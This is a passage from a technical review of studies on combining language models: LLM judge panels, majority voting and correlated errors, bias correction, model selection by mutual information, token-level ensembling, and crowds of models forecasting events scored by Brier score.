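Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, had reached a much more favourable conclusion about panels. Their panel had three small models: Command R from Cohere, where the researchers worked, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In five of their six tests, the judges decided whether a chatbot's answer matched a reference answer. In the sixth, the researchers used the judges' scores to rank chatbots and compared the result with a ranking based on human votes. The panel agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did on all four tests where GPT-4 was also a judge, at less than a seventh of the cost.

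Kohli says the two studies differ because the earlier one compared its panel with the average judge, but Verga and colleagues reported results for GPT-4 and for each panel member separately. Their panel beat its best member on three of the six tests and fell slightly short on the other three. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the panel's agreement with people was 0.763, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best member scored 0.749 and the average member 0.736.

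The panel beat the average member on all six tests. Kohli's panel also beat its average judge on MNLI, where it was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the average judge. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because a vote can improve on a typical member while falling short of the best one, especially when the best one is well ahead of the rest.

GPT-4 was also a weak baseline for the panel on Natural Questions. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was using its own knowledge instead of just comparing the answer with the reference. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its score from 0.627 to 0.725. No single judge was best on every test, so a panel is a sensible choice for a developer who has no checked answers for comparing judges.

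A much broader test suggests that panels don't usually beat their best member. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, examined every combination of three models from pools of 20 to 30. A majority vote beat the strongest member in 9.95% of combinations on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, 4.68% on questions about common misconceptions, and 0.61% on questions that required facts from several documents. In every combination, another member correctly answered at least one question that the strongest member got wrong. An *oracle*, an imaginary selector that picks the correct answer whenever any member gives it, would so have beaten the strongest member every time. A majority vote can't pick a correct answer that only one member gives when the other two outvote it.

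Till and colleagues tested strong, evenly matched teams, which usually beat their best member. But in many of Kim's combinations, two weak models could outvote a strong one.

### Why models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether using different companies' models avoids shared errors. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement would arise even between models with nothing in common, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

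Models were more likely to share errors if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for those factors. In one case, models from Google and the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

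In Kohli's panel, judges from the same company made only slightly more similar errors than judges from different companies, with average error correlations of about 0.44 and 0.39. The three pairs with the most similar errors were all from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Gemini and Meta's Llama 4 Scout had the lowest correlation, 0.16. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven companies, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. A developer who wants judges that make different errors has to measure how much their errors overlap on answers already checked for correctness.

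Neither study establishes why stronger models' errors are more alike. The models may have learned from much of the same text. As models improve, more of the questions they still get wrong may also be misleading or have a faulty answer key, and any good model would be marked wrong on those.

Shared errors also distort a judge's scores. If a judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it marks that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models because they marked down correct answers that differed from their own.

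### A bias that most judges share

Judges can share a general bias as well as particular mistakes. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had marked the feedback from six models as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid pieces but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. The researchers call this *agreeableness bias*.

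The problem barely affects overall accuracy, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted everything would have been right about 92% of the time. The bias also makes good and bad models look more alike. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback. If 90% of a model's feedback is valid, the judge will accept 0.90 × 96% + 0.10 × 75%, or 93.9% of it. If only 80% is valid, the judge will still accept 91.8%, so a ten-point difference in quality shows up as a difference of about two points.

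A majority vote does not correct this bias, because most of the judges share it. The majority caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, and 26% of it got past all 14 judges. When four objections were enough to reject a piece, the panel caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5% but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

A bias this regular is easier to correct in a total than in individual verdicts. In the example above, someone who knows the judge's two acceptance rates can work back from 93.9% to the true figure of 90%. Jain and colleagues estimated these rates from the human marks and used them to correct each model's overall score. With five marked models, their estimate for the sixth was within about 1.2 percentage points of the truth, while the best voting rule had a maximum error of 2.8 points. The correction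 gives a more accurate score for the model but does not identify which pieces of feedback were invalid.

### Thirty-two newer judges

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (September 2026), Li, Yu and Li tested a larger and more recent panel on the three datasets that Kohli had used. The panel included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Dataset | Average judge | Best judge | Panel of 32 | Items all 32 got wrong |
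|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 66.0% | 72.0% | 68.6% | 38 |
| SNLI | 81.2% | 85.3% | 86.5% | 8 |
| AlphaNLI | 90.6% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 4 |

The panel beat its average member on every dataset, but it beat its best member only on SNLI. On MNLI, the newer models matched the human majority no more often than Kohli's models did, although they are generally far more capable. This is further evidence that many of the remaining "errors" on MNLI reflect disputed labels.

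By Kohli's formula, the 32 judges provided 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. But that formula records only whether a verdict matches the majority label. It treats all wrong labels alike and ignores how many people chose each one. Li and colleagues therefore added two measures that use all 100 human labels:

| What the effective size measures | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong verdicts | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
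| Closeness to the spread of human labels | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Variety in how judges depart from the human labels | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The second row gives the number of randomly chosen people who would represent human opinion as well as the panel does. Suppose 60% of people label an item entailment, 30% neutral and 10% contradiction, and all 32 judges choose entailment. The panel has the majority label right, but the squared distance between its 100–0–0 split and the human 60–30–10 split is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.26. For a random sample of $m$ people, the expected squared distance is (1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²) / $m$, or 0.54 / $m$. The two are equal when $m$ is about 2.1, so on this item 32 judges who all choose the majority label represent human opinion only about as well as two randomly chosen people. The researchers averaged the distances over all items before making this comparison.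 They estimate that adding similar judges indefinitely would raise the sizes in the second row only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

The third row is higher because a panel can depart from human opinion in many ways without its average being any closer to human opinion. Suppose four judges label a set of items on which people split evenly between two labels. In one panel, the judges form two unrelated pairs, and the judges in each pair always agree. In another, the judges in each pair always disagree. The third measure gives both panels the same score because it counts only the strength of each relationship, not its direction. But the second panel always splits two against two, which matches the people exactly, while the first often votes four to none.

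The first row is most useful for choosing judges to label data by majority vote, the second for estimating the range of public opinion, and the third for finding judges that duplicate each other. Li and colleagues used the third row to look for better small panels. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and tried replacing one or two of them, both on the three datasets and on a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. In all eight cases, some replacement raised both variety and accuracy. Replacements chosen for variety raised it by 25–56% and accuracy by 0.1–1.1 percentage points, while those chosen for accuracy raised accuracy by 0.7–2.7 points.

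Selecting for variety often removed some of the strongest judges. In the seven-member SNLI panel, it replaced the most accurate and fourth most accurate judges with those ranked 30th and last out of 32, and the panel's accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.0%. The strong models had mostly voted the same way, while the weaker ones made different mistakes. However, the researchers chose each panel from thousands of candidates and measured the gains on the same items they had used to choose it. Some of the improvement is therefore likely to be luck, and the smallest gain was only one item in 1,000.

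Even without replacements, the five most accurate judges voting together beat the best single judge on all three language-inference datasets. They scored 73.3% against 72.0% on MNLI, 86.9% against 85.3% on SNLI and 93.8% against 93.5% on AlphaNLI. These panels also beat the full panel of 32 on every dataset.

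## Fifteen models voting on Colombian law questions

Kohli and Li and colleagues scored their panels against human opinion, which was divided on many items. Legal questions have firmer answers, because an article of a code or a court ruling can settle most of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions from ten areas of Colombian law.

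Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions. A legal assistant and three expert evaluators then reviewed them, and 93% needed at least one edit. Most areas of law had a single evaluator, and the team did no independent double marking, so the answer key probably contains some mistakes.

There are 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and one correct answer. One asks what happens when a contract term goes against the mandatory rules of the Commercial Code. The answer is absolute nullity, and the wrong options are relative nullity and two versions of "non-existence". The other 737 questions call for written answers, which two model judges compared with an expert's reference answer. No model averaged more than 0.451 out of 1 for correctness on these. The researchers tried voting only on the multiple-choice questions, where it just means counting the letters the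 models chose.

The models range from 2024 releases, such as Cohere's Command R, to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. All of them ran at a temperature of zero and without web access. Each answered every question only once, so the test measures accuracy but not consistency.

### The vote, the best model and the oracle

| | Correct answers out of 305 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 227 | 74.6% |
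| Majority vote of all 15 | 257 | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 276 | 90.5% |
| Oracle (at least one model correct) | 300 | 98.4% |

The vote scored almost ten points higher than the average model. It beat 11 of the 15 models but lost to the other four. It was also far less accurate than it would have been if the models' errors were independent. If 15 models were each right 74.6% of the time and made errors independently, at least eight would be right on about 98% of the questions.

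Instead, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues do not give the formula behind this figure, and questions that only one model got wrong may inflate it, because agreement on those is automatic. Even so, the figure suggests that most of the wrong votes on a question went to one option, which made that option hard to outvote.

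On 27 questions, three or fewer of the 15 models were right. A correct answer with only three votes can't win, because the other 12 votes are split among three options, and at least one of those must get four or more. These 27 questions therefore account for more than half of the vote's 48 errors. Some of these questions were poor. Of the five that every model missed, two had "both" or "none" as the correct option, one referred to a document that the models did not have, and the researchers classed the other two as ambiguous or a matter of contested doctrine.

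Manrique and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude from the oracle's score that the collective "knows" the answer but that no rule can extract it without supervision. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵), which is slightly higher than the oracle's score for the 15 models. A high oracle score from a large group is therefore weak evidence that its members know the answers. The study also reports only one rule for extracting the answer, an equal vote of all 15 models. A vote among the strongest four might have done better, as the top five did in Li and colleagues' panel, although the four gave very similar answers, which would limit the gain. Some of that similarity is inevitable, because two models that are each right on 90% of the questions must agree on at least 80%.

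### How two weaker models outvote a stronger one

Suppose a strong model correctly answers "absolute nullity" to the contract question and two weaker models answer "non-existence". The wrong answer wins two to one. Whether voting helps overall depends on how often this happens compared with how often the two weaker models correct the strong one.

Take 1,000 true-or-false questions, a strong model that is right on 900 and two weaker models that are each right on 800. The strong model's errors are unrelated to those of the other two. The result then depends on how far the weaker models' errors overlap:

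| | Weaker models err independently | Weaker models make the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model right, both others wrong (vote loses a correct answer) | 36 | 180 |
| Strong model wrong, both others right (vote gains a correct answer) | 64 | 80 |
| Correct answers from the vote | 928 | 800 |

Each model has the same accuracy in both columns, but the vote gets 28 more questions right than the strong model in one column and 100 fewer in the other. The vote does worse where the two weaker models always agree, because the strong model's answer then never changes the result.

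Independent errors aren't always enough for the vote to beat the strong model either. If the weaker models made independent errors but were each right on only 750 questions, the vote would be right on 900, the same as the strong model alone. If they were right on fewer, the vote would do worse than the strong model.

On a four-option question, two weaker models can also choose different wrong answers. If the strong model is right, the result is a three-way tie, which a sensible rule could settle in its favour. Such ties are rare if wrong answers cluster on one option as heavily as they did in the Colombian test.

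Kim sets out the general formula for three models. Let $B$ be the best member's accuracy, $D$ the share of questions that a pair of members both get wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and $F$ the share that all three get wrong. Adding up the three pairs' joint errors gives $3D$, which counts a question once if exactly two members fail and three times if all three do. The vote is therefore wrong on a share $3D - 2F$ of the questions, and its gain over the best member is

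$$G = 1 - B - 3D + 2F$$

In the left-hand column, $B$ is 0.9, $3D$ is 0.08 and $F$ is 0.004, so $G$ is 0.028, or 28 questions in 1,000. In the right-hand column, $3D$ is 0.24 and $F$ is 0.02, so $G$ is −0.1.

### Gains and losses across three benchmarks

The Colombian result comes from one group of models voting on one test, but Kim's audit of three-model votes shows that it isn't unusual. As the previous section reported, the vote beat the strongest member in only about 10% of trios on MMLU-Pro, 5% on TruthfulQA (the misconception questions) and under 1% on MuSiQue (the multi-document questions). On average, voting scored 3.7, 2.7 and 7.1 percentage points lower on these tests than the strongest member alone.

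This is because two other members outvoted the strongest member when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong. In the table above, the ratio is about 2.7 on MMLU-Pro, 3.3 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on MuSiQue.

These comparisons put voting at a disadvantage because they assume that the developer already knows which member is strongest. Kim also picked the strongest member using a random half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half. The vote now beat that member in 16.2% of trios on MMLU-Pro, 12.8% on TruthfulQA and 3.4% on MuSiQue. On MMLU-Pro, each half had about 226 questions, and the member that came first on one half also came first or tied for first on the other in about 84% of cases, so a couple of hundred checked answers were usually enough to find the best of three models.

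The MuSiQue figure also comes from a vote that no developer could run without already knowing the right answers. MuSiQue answers are free text, and Kim counted the trio as right on a question if at least two members were correct, however they had worded their answers. When Kim counted matching answers instead, the vote beat the strongest member in only three of 1,140 trios.

According to the audit, a simple diversity score is also a poor basis for picking models. One such score is the share of questions that two models don't both get right. Across trios, it had a rank correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the three models' average error rate, so a developer who maximised it would mostly pick weak models.

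### Sorting texts into categories

Kamen and Kamen (2025), in *Majority Rules*, report one of the largest gains from combining models. Ten models sorted 8,660 texts into an advertising industry taxonomy of 698 categories, and a text could belong to several categories at once. The researchers scored the results by F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's categories that a human expert had also chosen) and recall (the share of the expert's categories that the model found). If $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall,

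$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best single model, Claude 3.5, scored an F1 of 0.55, and the ensemble of ten models scored 0.92. That is an improvement of 67%, although the paper's abstract reports up to 65%. Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek scored 0.52 each alone and 0.73 as a pair.

The single models' main fault was naming too many categories. Claude found 79% of the expert's categories, but the expert had chosen fewer than half of the categories it named. To remove the extra categories, the ensemble gives each one a relevance score based on the share of models that chose it, how specific it is and how close it is to the other models' choices, and keeps those scoring at least 0.65.

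One of the texts is a passage from a fantasy novel. Nine of the ten models labelled it "Fiction" and six "Young Adult Literature", which were the expert's two choices. The models also suggested "Genetics", "Pop Culture" and "Religion & Spirituality", but each of these labels came from at most two models, and the filter removed them all.

The comparison with Claude isn't entirely fair, because no single model's responses were filtered. A fairer test would draw ten responses from Claude alone and keep only the categories that recur. Without that test, it's impossible to tell how much of the gain came from using different models and how much from discarding unsupported labels.

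Kamen and Kamen also chose the 0.65 threshold on the same texts they used to report the result. This choice can't explain most of the gain, since F1 was 0.88 at a threshold of 0.60 and 0.85 at 0.70. Even the worst of the ten thresholds gave 0.58.

The paper has other problems. In its example, the relevance score is the product of three parts, each at most 1. "Young Adult Literature", with six votes out of ten, could therefore score no more than 0.6 and should have failed the filter, but the paper gives it 0.79. The results table lists an accuracy of 100% with a recall of 45%, which is impossible under the paper's definition of accuracy. The paper also suggests that ensembles might surpass human experts, but its test can't support this because it counts every departure from the expert's labels as an error.

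Still, there are good reasons to expect combining models to help more here than on the law exam. With 698 categories, two models that each add a wrong label will often add different ones, whereas on a four-option question, with only three wrong answers, they are more likely to choose the same one. Nine of the ten models also scored between 0.47 and 0.55, so there was no much better model for the others to outvote.

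### Ranking abstracts for systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers all the research on a question, often a medical one. Reviewers search databases and read thousands of abstracts to find the few studies that meet their criteria. Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade (2026), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Abstract Screening towards Automated Systematic Reviews*, tested whether three small models could rank the relevant studies near the top. They used 28 reviews with 66,622 documents in total. In the average review, 5.8% of the documents were relevant.

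GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answered one question about every abstract for each of the review's criteria, and explained their answers. A separate program scored each answer between 0 and 1 according to how positive it was. The researchers averaged the three models' scores on each question and ranked the documents by the sum of these averages.

They call this majority voting, but averaging keeps information that a vote discards. If one model scores a study 0.9 on a criterion and the other two score it 0.4, the average is 0.57, which ranks it above a study that all three score at 0.5. A yes-or-no vote with a cut-off of 0.5 would reject the first study two to one.

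To find 95% of the relevant studies in a randomly ordered pile, a reviewer would expect to read 95% of the abstracts. The rankings reduced this considerably:

| Type of review | Best single model | Three models averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments (20 reviews) | 47% | 34% |
| Diagnostic tests (8 reviews) | 42% | 27% |

These savings are theoretical, because a reviewer working down the list would not know when they had reached the 95% point. But the comparison with single models is fair, since each used the same questions and scoring program as the ensemble. The ensemble also beat every member on mean average precision, a standard measure of how near the top the relevant studies appear. It scored 0.462 on treatments, against 0.395 for the best member, and 0.341 on diagnostic tests, against 0.271.

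The researchers did not have the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro screen the abstracts by itself, so one stronger model might have matched the three small ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro served only as an adjudicator that read the three models' answers and gave its own verdict. This cost more than 14 times as much as averaging and produced worse rankings.

Combining models suited this task because no model was far ahead of the others on every measure and their scores were only moderately correlated (0.48 to 0.56). A ranking can also improve without a majority of models being right about any particular study, as long as the relevant studies rise on average. Akinseloyin and colleagues also tried letting the models read one another's answers and revise their own before averaging. The revised answers were more alike, and averaging them gave slightly worse rankings than averaging the originals, at almost five times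 the cost.

### Choosing members for what they add

The most accurate models don't necessarily make the best team, because the second model may add little to the first. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, select members by *mutual information*, which measures how much the members' answers reduce uncertainty about the correct answer. An exact copy of a model already in the team adds no mutual information, however accurate it is.

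Their procedure starts with the most informative single model and repeatedly adds whichever model contributes the most new information. If $Y$ is the correct answer, $X_j$ the candidate's answer and $X_S$ the answers of the current team, the contribution is

$$\Delta(j \mid S) = I(Y; X_j \mid X_S)$$

When errors are equally likely on true and false statements, this splits into three parts:

$$\Delta(j \mid S) = I(Y; X_j) - I(X_j; X_S) + I(E_j; E_S)$$

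The first term on the right is the information the candidate's answer provides on its own. The second subtracts its overlap with the team's existing answers. The last measures how well the team's errors, $E_S$, predict the candidate's, $E_j$. It counts in the candidate's favour because predictable errors can be useful. Suppose model C is wrong exactly when models A and B disagree. On true-or-false questions, a developer can then always get the right answer by accepting C's answer when A and B agree and reversing it when they disagree. A majority vote would still fail whenever A and B made the same mistake.

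Turkmen and colleagues exploit such patterns by replacing the vote with a lookup table. For each combination of answers, such as "true, true, false", the table records which answer was usually correct on a set of checked questions.

The test used 4,183 medical exam questions, each turned into two true-or-false questions, with 80% of the data used to choose the team and fill in the table. On the remaining questions, the best five-model team chosen for information was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models and 16.9% for GPT-5-chat alone in one run. Choosing for information therefore improved on the best single model by about half a percentage point, while choosing for accuracy gained nothing. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a six-model team chosen for information was wrong 14.1% of the time, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate models and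 15.0% for GPT-4.1 alone in one run.

The difference comes from which models were chosen. The four most accurate models on the medical questions all came from OpenAI and tended to get the same questions wrong. The information method chose two of these and added Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were 5 to 10 points less accurate but made different mistakes. A variant that left out the last term of the formula, and so simply penalised overlap, included models that were only 66–67% accurate, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

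Adding more models eventually made the results worse. Five models can produce 32 combinations of true-or-false answers, but 12 can produce 4,096. With about 6,700 checked questions to fill the table, many combinations rarely appeared, so the table became unreliable.

Even a perfect table would have a limit. Turkmen and colleagues derive it for models that are all equally accurate and whose errors all have the same underlying correlation $\rho$. If each model has accuracy $\alpha$, the error rate of an unlimited number of them approaches

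$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are 80% accurate, with the average correlation of 0.55 that the researchers estimated on the medical questions, the limit is about 12.8%.

### Combining models one token at a time

All of these methods use the models' finished answers. Software can also combine the models' predictions as they write. At each step, every model computes probabilities for the next token, the software averages them and picks a token, and all the models continue from the same text. This can produce an answer that none of the models would have written alone.

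Models divide text into different tokens, so the software has to match one model's vocabulary to another's, and it makes mistakes. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, describe a case in which two models had written "epineph", the start of "epinephrine". One model's next token was "rine", but the software matched it to a token consisting of a space and an "r", so the plain average broke the word in two.

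The researchers' method, CoRE, reduces the influence of tokens on which the models disagree sharply. One model is the main model and the others are assistants. If an assistant's probability for a token differs by $\delta$ from the average of all the models, CoRE multiplies that probability by

$$s = e^{-\delta/\sigma}$$

with $\sigma$ set to 0.5. A difference of 0.1 leaves 82% of the assistant's probability for the token, and a difference of 0.5 leaves 37%. CoRE also gives more weight overall to a model that stays close to the average and concentrates its probability on a few tokens. In the example this restored "epinephrine", which the benchmark marked correct. One of the models had answered "adrenaline" on its own, which is the same hormone, but the benchmark accepted only an exact match.

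Zeng and colleagues tested CoRE with five small open models, four ways of matching vocabularies and six benchmarks. Ensembles using CoRE scored higher than the same ensembles without it, by an average of 1.3 points with two models and 2.8 points with three. With three models, CoRE beat the best single model on four of the six benchmarks under every matching method, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. On a summarisation test, it did so with only one matching method. It never did so on MMLU, where the best single model scored 71.3% and the best result with CoRE was 70.9%.

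CoRE is good at repairing matching errors, which are specific to one pair of vocabularies. It helps less when most of the models favour the same wrong token, because the average then favours that token too, and CoRE gives less weight to an assistant model that disagrees by favouring the right one.

### The data and access each method needs

| Method | Checked answers needed | Access to the models |
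|---|---|---|
| Equal majority vote | None | Final answers |
| Best single model | Enough to compare the candidates | Final answers |
| Agreement filter (Kamen and Kamen) | Expert-labelled texts to set the threshold | Lists of categories |
| Averaged scores (Akinseloyin and colleagues) | None to produce the ranking | Answers with explanations, and a program to score them |
| Selection by information (Turkmen and colleagues) | Several thousand in the tests, answered by every candidate | Final answers |
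| CoRE (Zeng and colleagues) | None to set the weights, but the researchers used benchmark scores to pick the models | Probabilities for every token |

CoRE needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with many commercial models, whose providers don't reveal them in full. Selecting by information works with any model, but a developer with thousands of checked answers can also identify the best single model with some confidence. On the medical questions, that model came within about half a percentage point of the selected team with a fifth as many calls.

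## Fifteen models forecasting events

A law question already has a right answer, but a forecast is a probability, so developers can average models' forecasts instead of counting votes. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. They gave 12 models 31 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website, within two days of each question's opening. The subjects included interest rates, literary prizes and air quality in India. Each model answered three times, and the researchers used the median answer as the models' combined forecast. They compared it with the median forecast of the people in the tournament, which had 925 human entrants.

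They scored both crowds with the *Brier score*, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting. If $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one question is

$$(p-y)^2$$

and the overall score is the average across questions. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so anyone can get 0.25 without knowing anything about the questions.

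The models scored 0.20 and the people 0.19. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.850), and Schoenegger and colleagues concluded that a crowd of models can rival a human one. But 31 questions are too few to show that two forecasters are equally good. Scores varied so much between questions that the margin of error on the difference was about 0.08, so the true difference could be anywhere from 0.09 in the people's favor to 0.07 in the models' favor. The test could easily have missed a difference larger than the models' lead over a constant forecast of 50%, which was only 0.05.

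The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a chosen margin. The two crowds passed with a margin of 0.081, which they call "quite wide". Someone who answered 50% to every question would have been only 0.06 behind the human crowd, which is less than that margin. The researchers also treated the two sets of scores as unrelated, although both crowds had answered the same questions. Comparing the scores question by question would probably have given a more precise result.

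The median did better than the average model, which scored 0.23, but GPT-4 alone beat it with 0.15. Some of that lead is probably luck, since GPT-4 was the best of 12 models on a short test. The models also leaned towards "yes", with an average forecast of 57% when only 45% of the events happened. A median can't remove a bias that most of the models share, just as voting couldn't remove the feedback judges' agreeableness.

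In a second experiment, the researchers showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's median and let them revise their forecasts. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's original forecast with the human median scored slightly better, at 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

### Three ways to average probabilities

The mean and the median are the most familiar rules for combining probabilities. Log-odds averaging first converts each probability to odds, so that 99% becomes 99 to 1, and then takes the logarithm. It averages the logarithms and converts the result back into a probability:

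$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\ell}}, \qquad \bar\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

If three models forecast 60%, 70% and 99%, the rules give quite different answers:

| Rule | Combined forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 76% | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Median | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Log-odds average | 88% | 0.02 | 0.77 |

The median would be the same if the highest forecast were 71% instead of 99%. Log-odds averaging gives the 99% forecast the most influence, because going from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11. This improves the combined forecast if the 99% reflects information missing from the other forecasts, but makes it worse if the 99% is overconfident.

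With the Brier score, the mean has a guaranteed advantage over the models that go into it:

$$(\bar p-y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the score of the mean forecast. On the right, the first term is the average score of the individual forecasts, and the second measures how far apart they are. In the example, if the event doesn't happen, the three forecasts have an average score of 0.610 and a spread of 0.027, so their mean scores 0.583. The spread can't be negative, so the mean can never score worse than the average member. It would beat the average member even if every forecast were a random number, so a crowd should be compared with something harder to beat, such as its best member, human forecasters or a constant forecast of 50%.

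### The crowd against a constant 50%

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested more recent models on more questions. The 15 models ranged from Mistral 7B, small enough to run on a personal computer, to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The 254 questions came from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money on events and the price serves as their combined estimate of the probability. Each question had at least 75 traders. One asked whether the Doomsday Clock would stand at 60 seconds or less to midnight by the end of January 2026. Douven prompted the models to think briefly, use only what they had learned in training and finish with a probability. None had web search.

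All of these events had been settled by the time of the study, so some of the outcomes might have appeared in the models' training data. Douven therefore compared the averaging rules on 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, later than every model's training cutoff (the date its training data end). Of these questions, 44 came out "yes".

Douven trained two further rules on 160 older questions. One is a logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight. The other is a neural network, which can also respond to particular combinations of forecasts.

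| Method | Brier score on the 94 clean questions | Compared with always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.343 | 0.093 worse |
| Mean | 0.313 | 0.063 worse |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 0.014 worse |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 | |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 0.009 better |

Douven concludes that crowds of models can be wise, because both learned rules beat all 15 models and all of the fixed averages. That holds within the group, but the neural network's score of 0.264 is worse than that of a constant 50% forecast, so every individual model did worse than that forecast too. Only the logistic regression beat the constant forecast, and its lead of 0.009 on 94 questions could easily be chance. Douven's significance tests compare the learned rules with the mean, not with the constant forecast.

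The mean had an AUROC of 0.498, so it gave events that happened no higher probabilities than events that didn't. Its forecasts were confident but uninformative. If an event's true chance is $q$, a forecast of $p$ has an expected score of $q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$. On evenly balanced questions, someone who tossed a coin to choose between 25% and 75% would expect to score 0.25 + 0.25², or 0.3125, which is almost exactly what the mean scored.

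Douven suggests the mean beat the median because it captured more signal. A likelier explanation is that averaging conflicting forecasts tends to give a result closer to 50%, which helps when the forecasts are uninformative. Log-odds averaging, which tends to give more extreme results, did worse than the median.

The learned rules ranked events better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.633 for the logistic regression and 0.657 for the neural network. The crowd's forecasts therefore contained some information about what would happen, but not enough to make the resulting probabilities much more useful than no forecast.

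Other tests without search have had similar results. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites earlier work in which single models performed near chance. It also cites a test on 300 questions from Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, where leading models were overconfident and mostly did worse than the base rate, which is how often such events usually happen. The models in Schoenegger and colleagues' study may have done better partly because three of the 12 had internet access and the prompt included background on each question. Douven's models saw a one-sentence statement and had to keep their replies short, which may have worsened the forecasts of models that benefit from long reasoning.

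### How a poor forecaster can earn a weight

Nine of the 15 models received negative weights in the logistic regression, so a higher forecast from any of them lowered the combined forecast. This can make sense when models share a bias. If two models both give high probabilities to statements that sound exciting, and one of them responds to little else, its forecast mostly measures how exciting a statement sounds. Subtracting it from the other model's forecast removes some of the shared bias and leaves the more useful information.

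Douven found an example by running a program that searches for short formulas that reproduce the neural network's output. The simplest useful one was

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(p_{\text{Gemini Pro}}-p_{\text{Claude Haiku}})}}$$

If both models forecast 80%, the formula gives 50%. If Gemini Pro forecasts 80% and Claude Haiku 40%, it gives 60%. The formula scored 0.243 on the clean set, almost as good as the logistic regression with all 15 models, but about half of the questions in that set were also in the data used to find the formula.

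Douven takes this to show that the benefit comes from a few models whose errors complement each other. But the formula also can't give a forecast above 73% or below 27%, because the two probabilities differ by at most 1. Any forecaster that stays so close to 50% will score near 0.25. Staying close to 50% could also explain most of the logistic regression's 0.072 improvement on the mean, since always answering 50% would have achieved 0.063 of that.

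The results on individual questions support the same conclusion. The logistic regression beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, but by larger amounts than it lost on the others. A constant forecast of 50% shows the same pattern against a forecaster who says 80%, losing by 0.21 when the event happens and winning by 0.39 when it doesn't.

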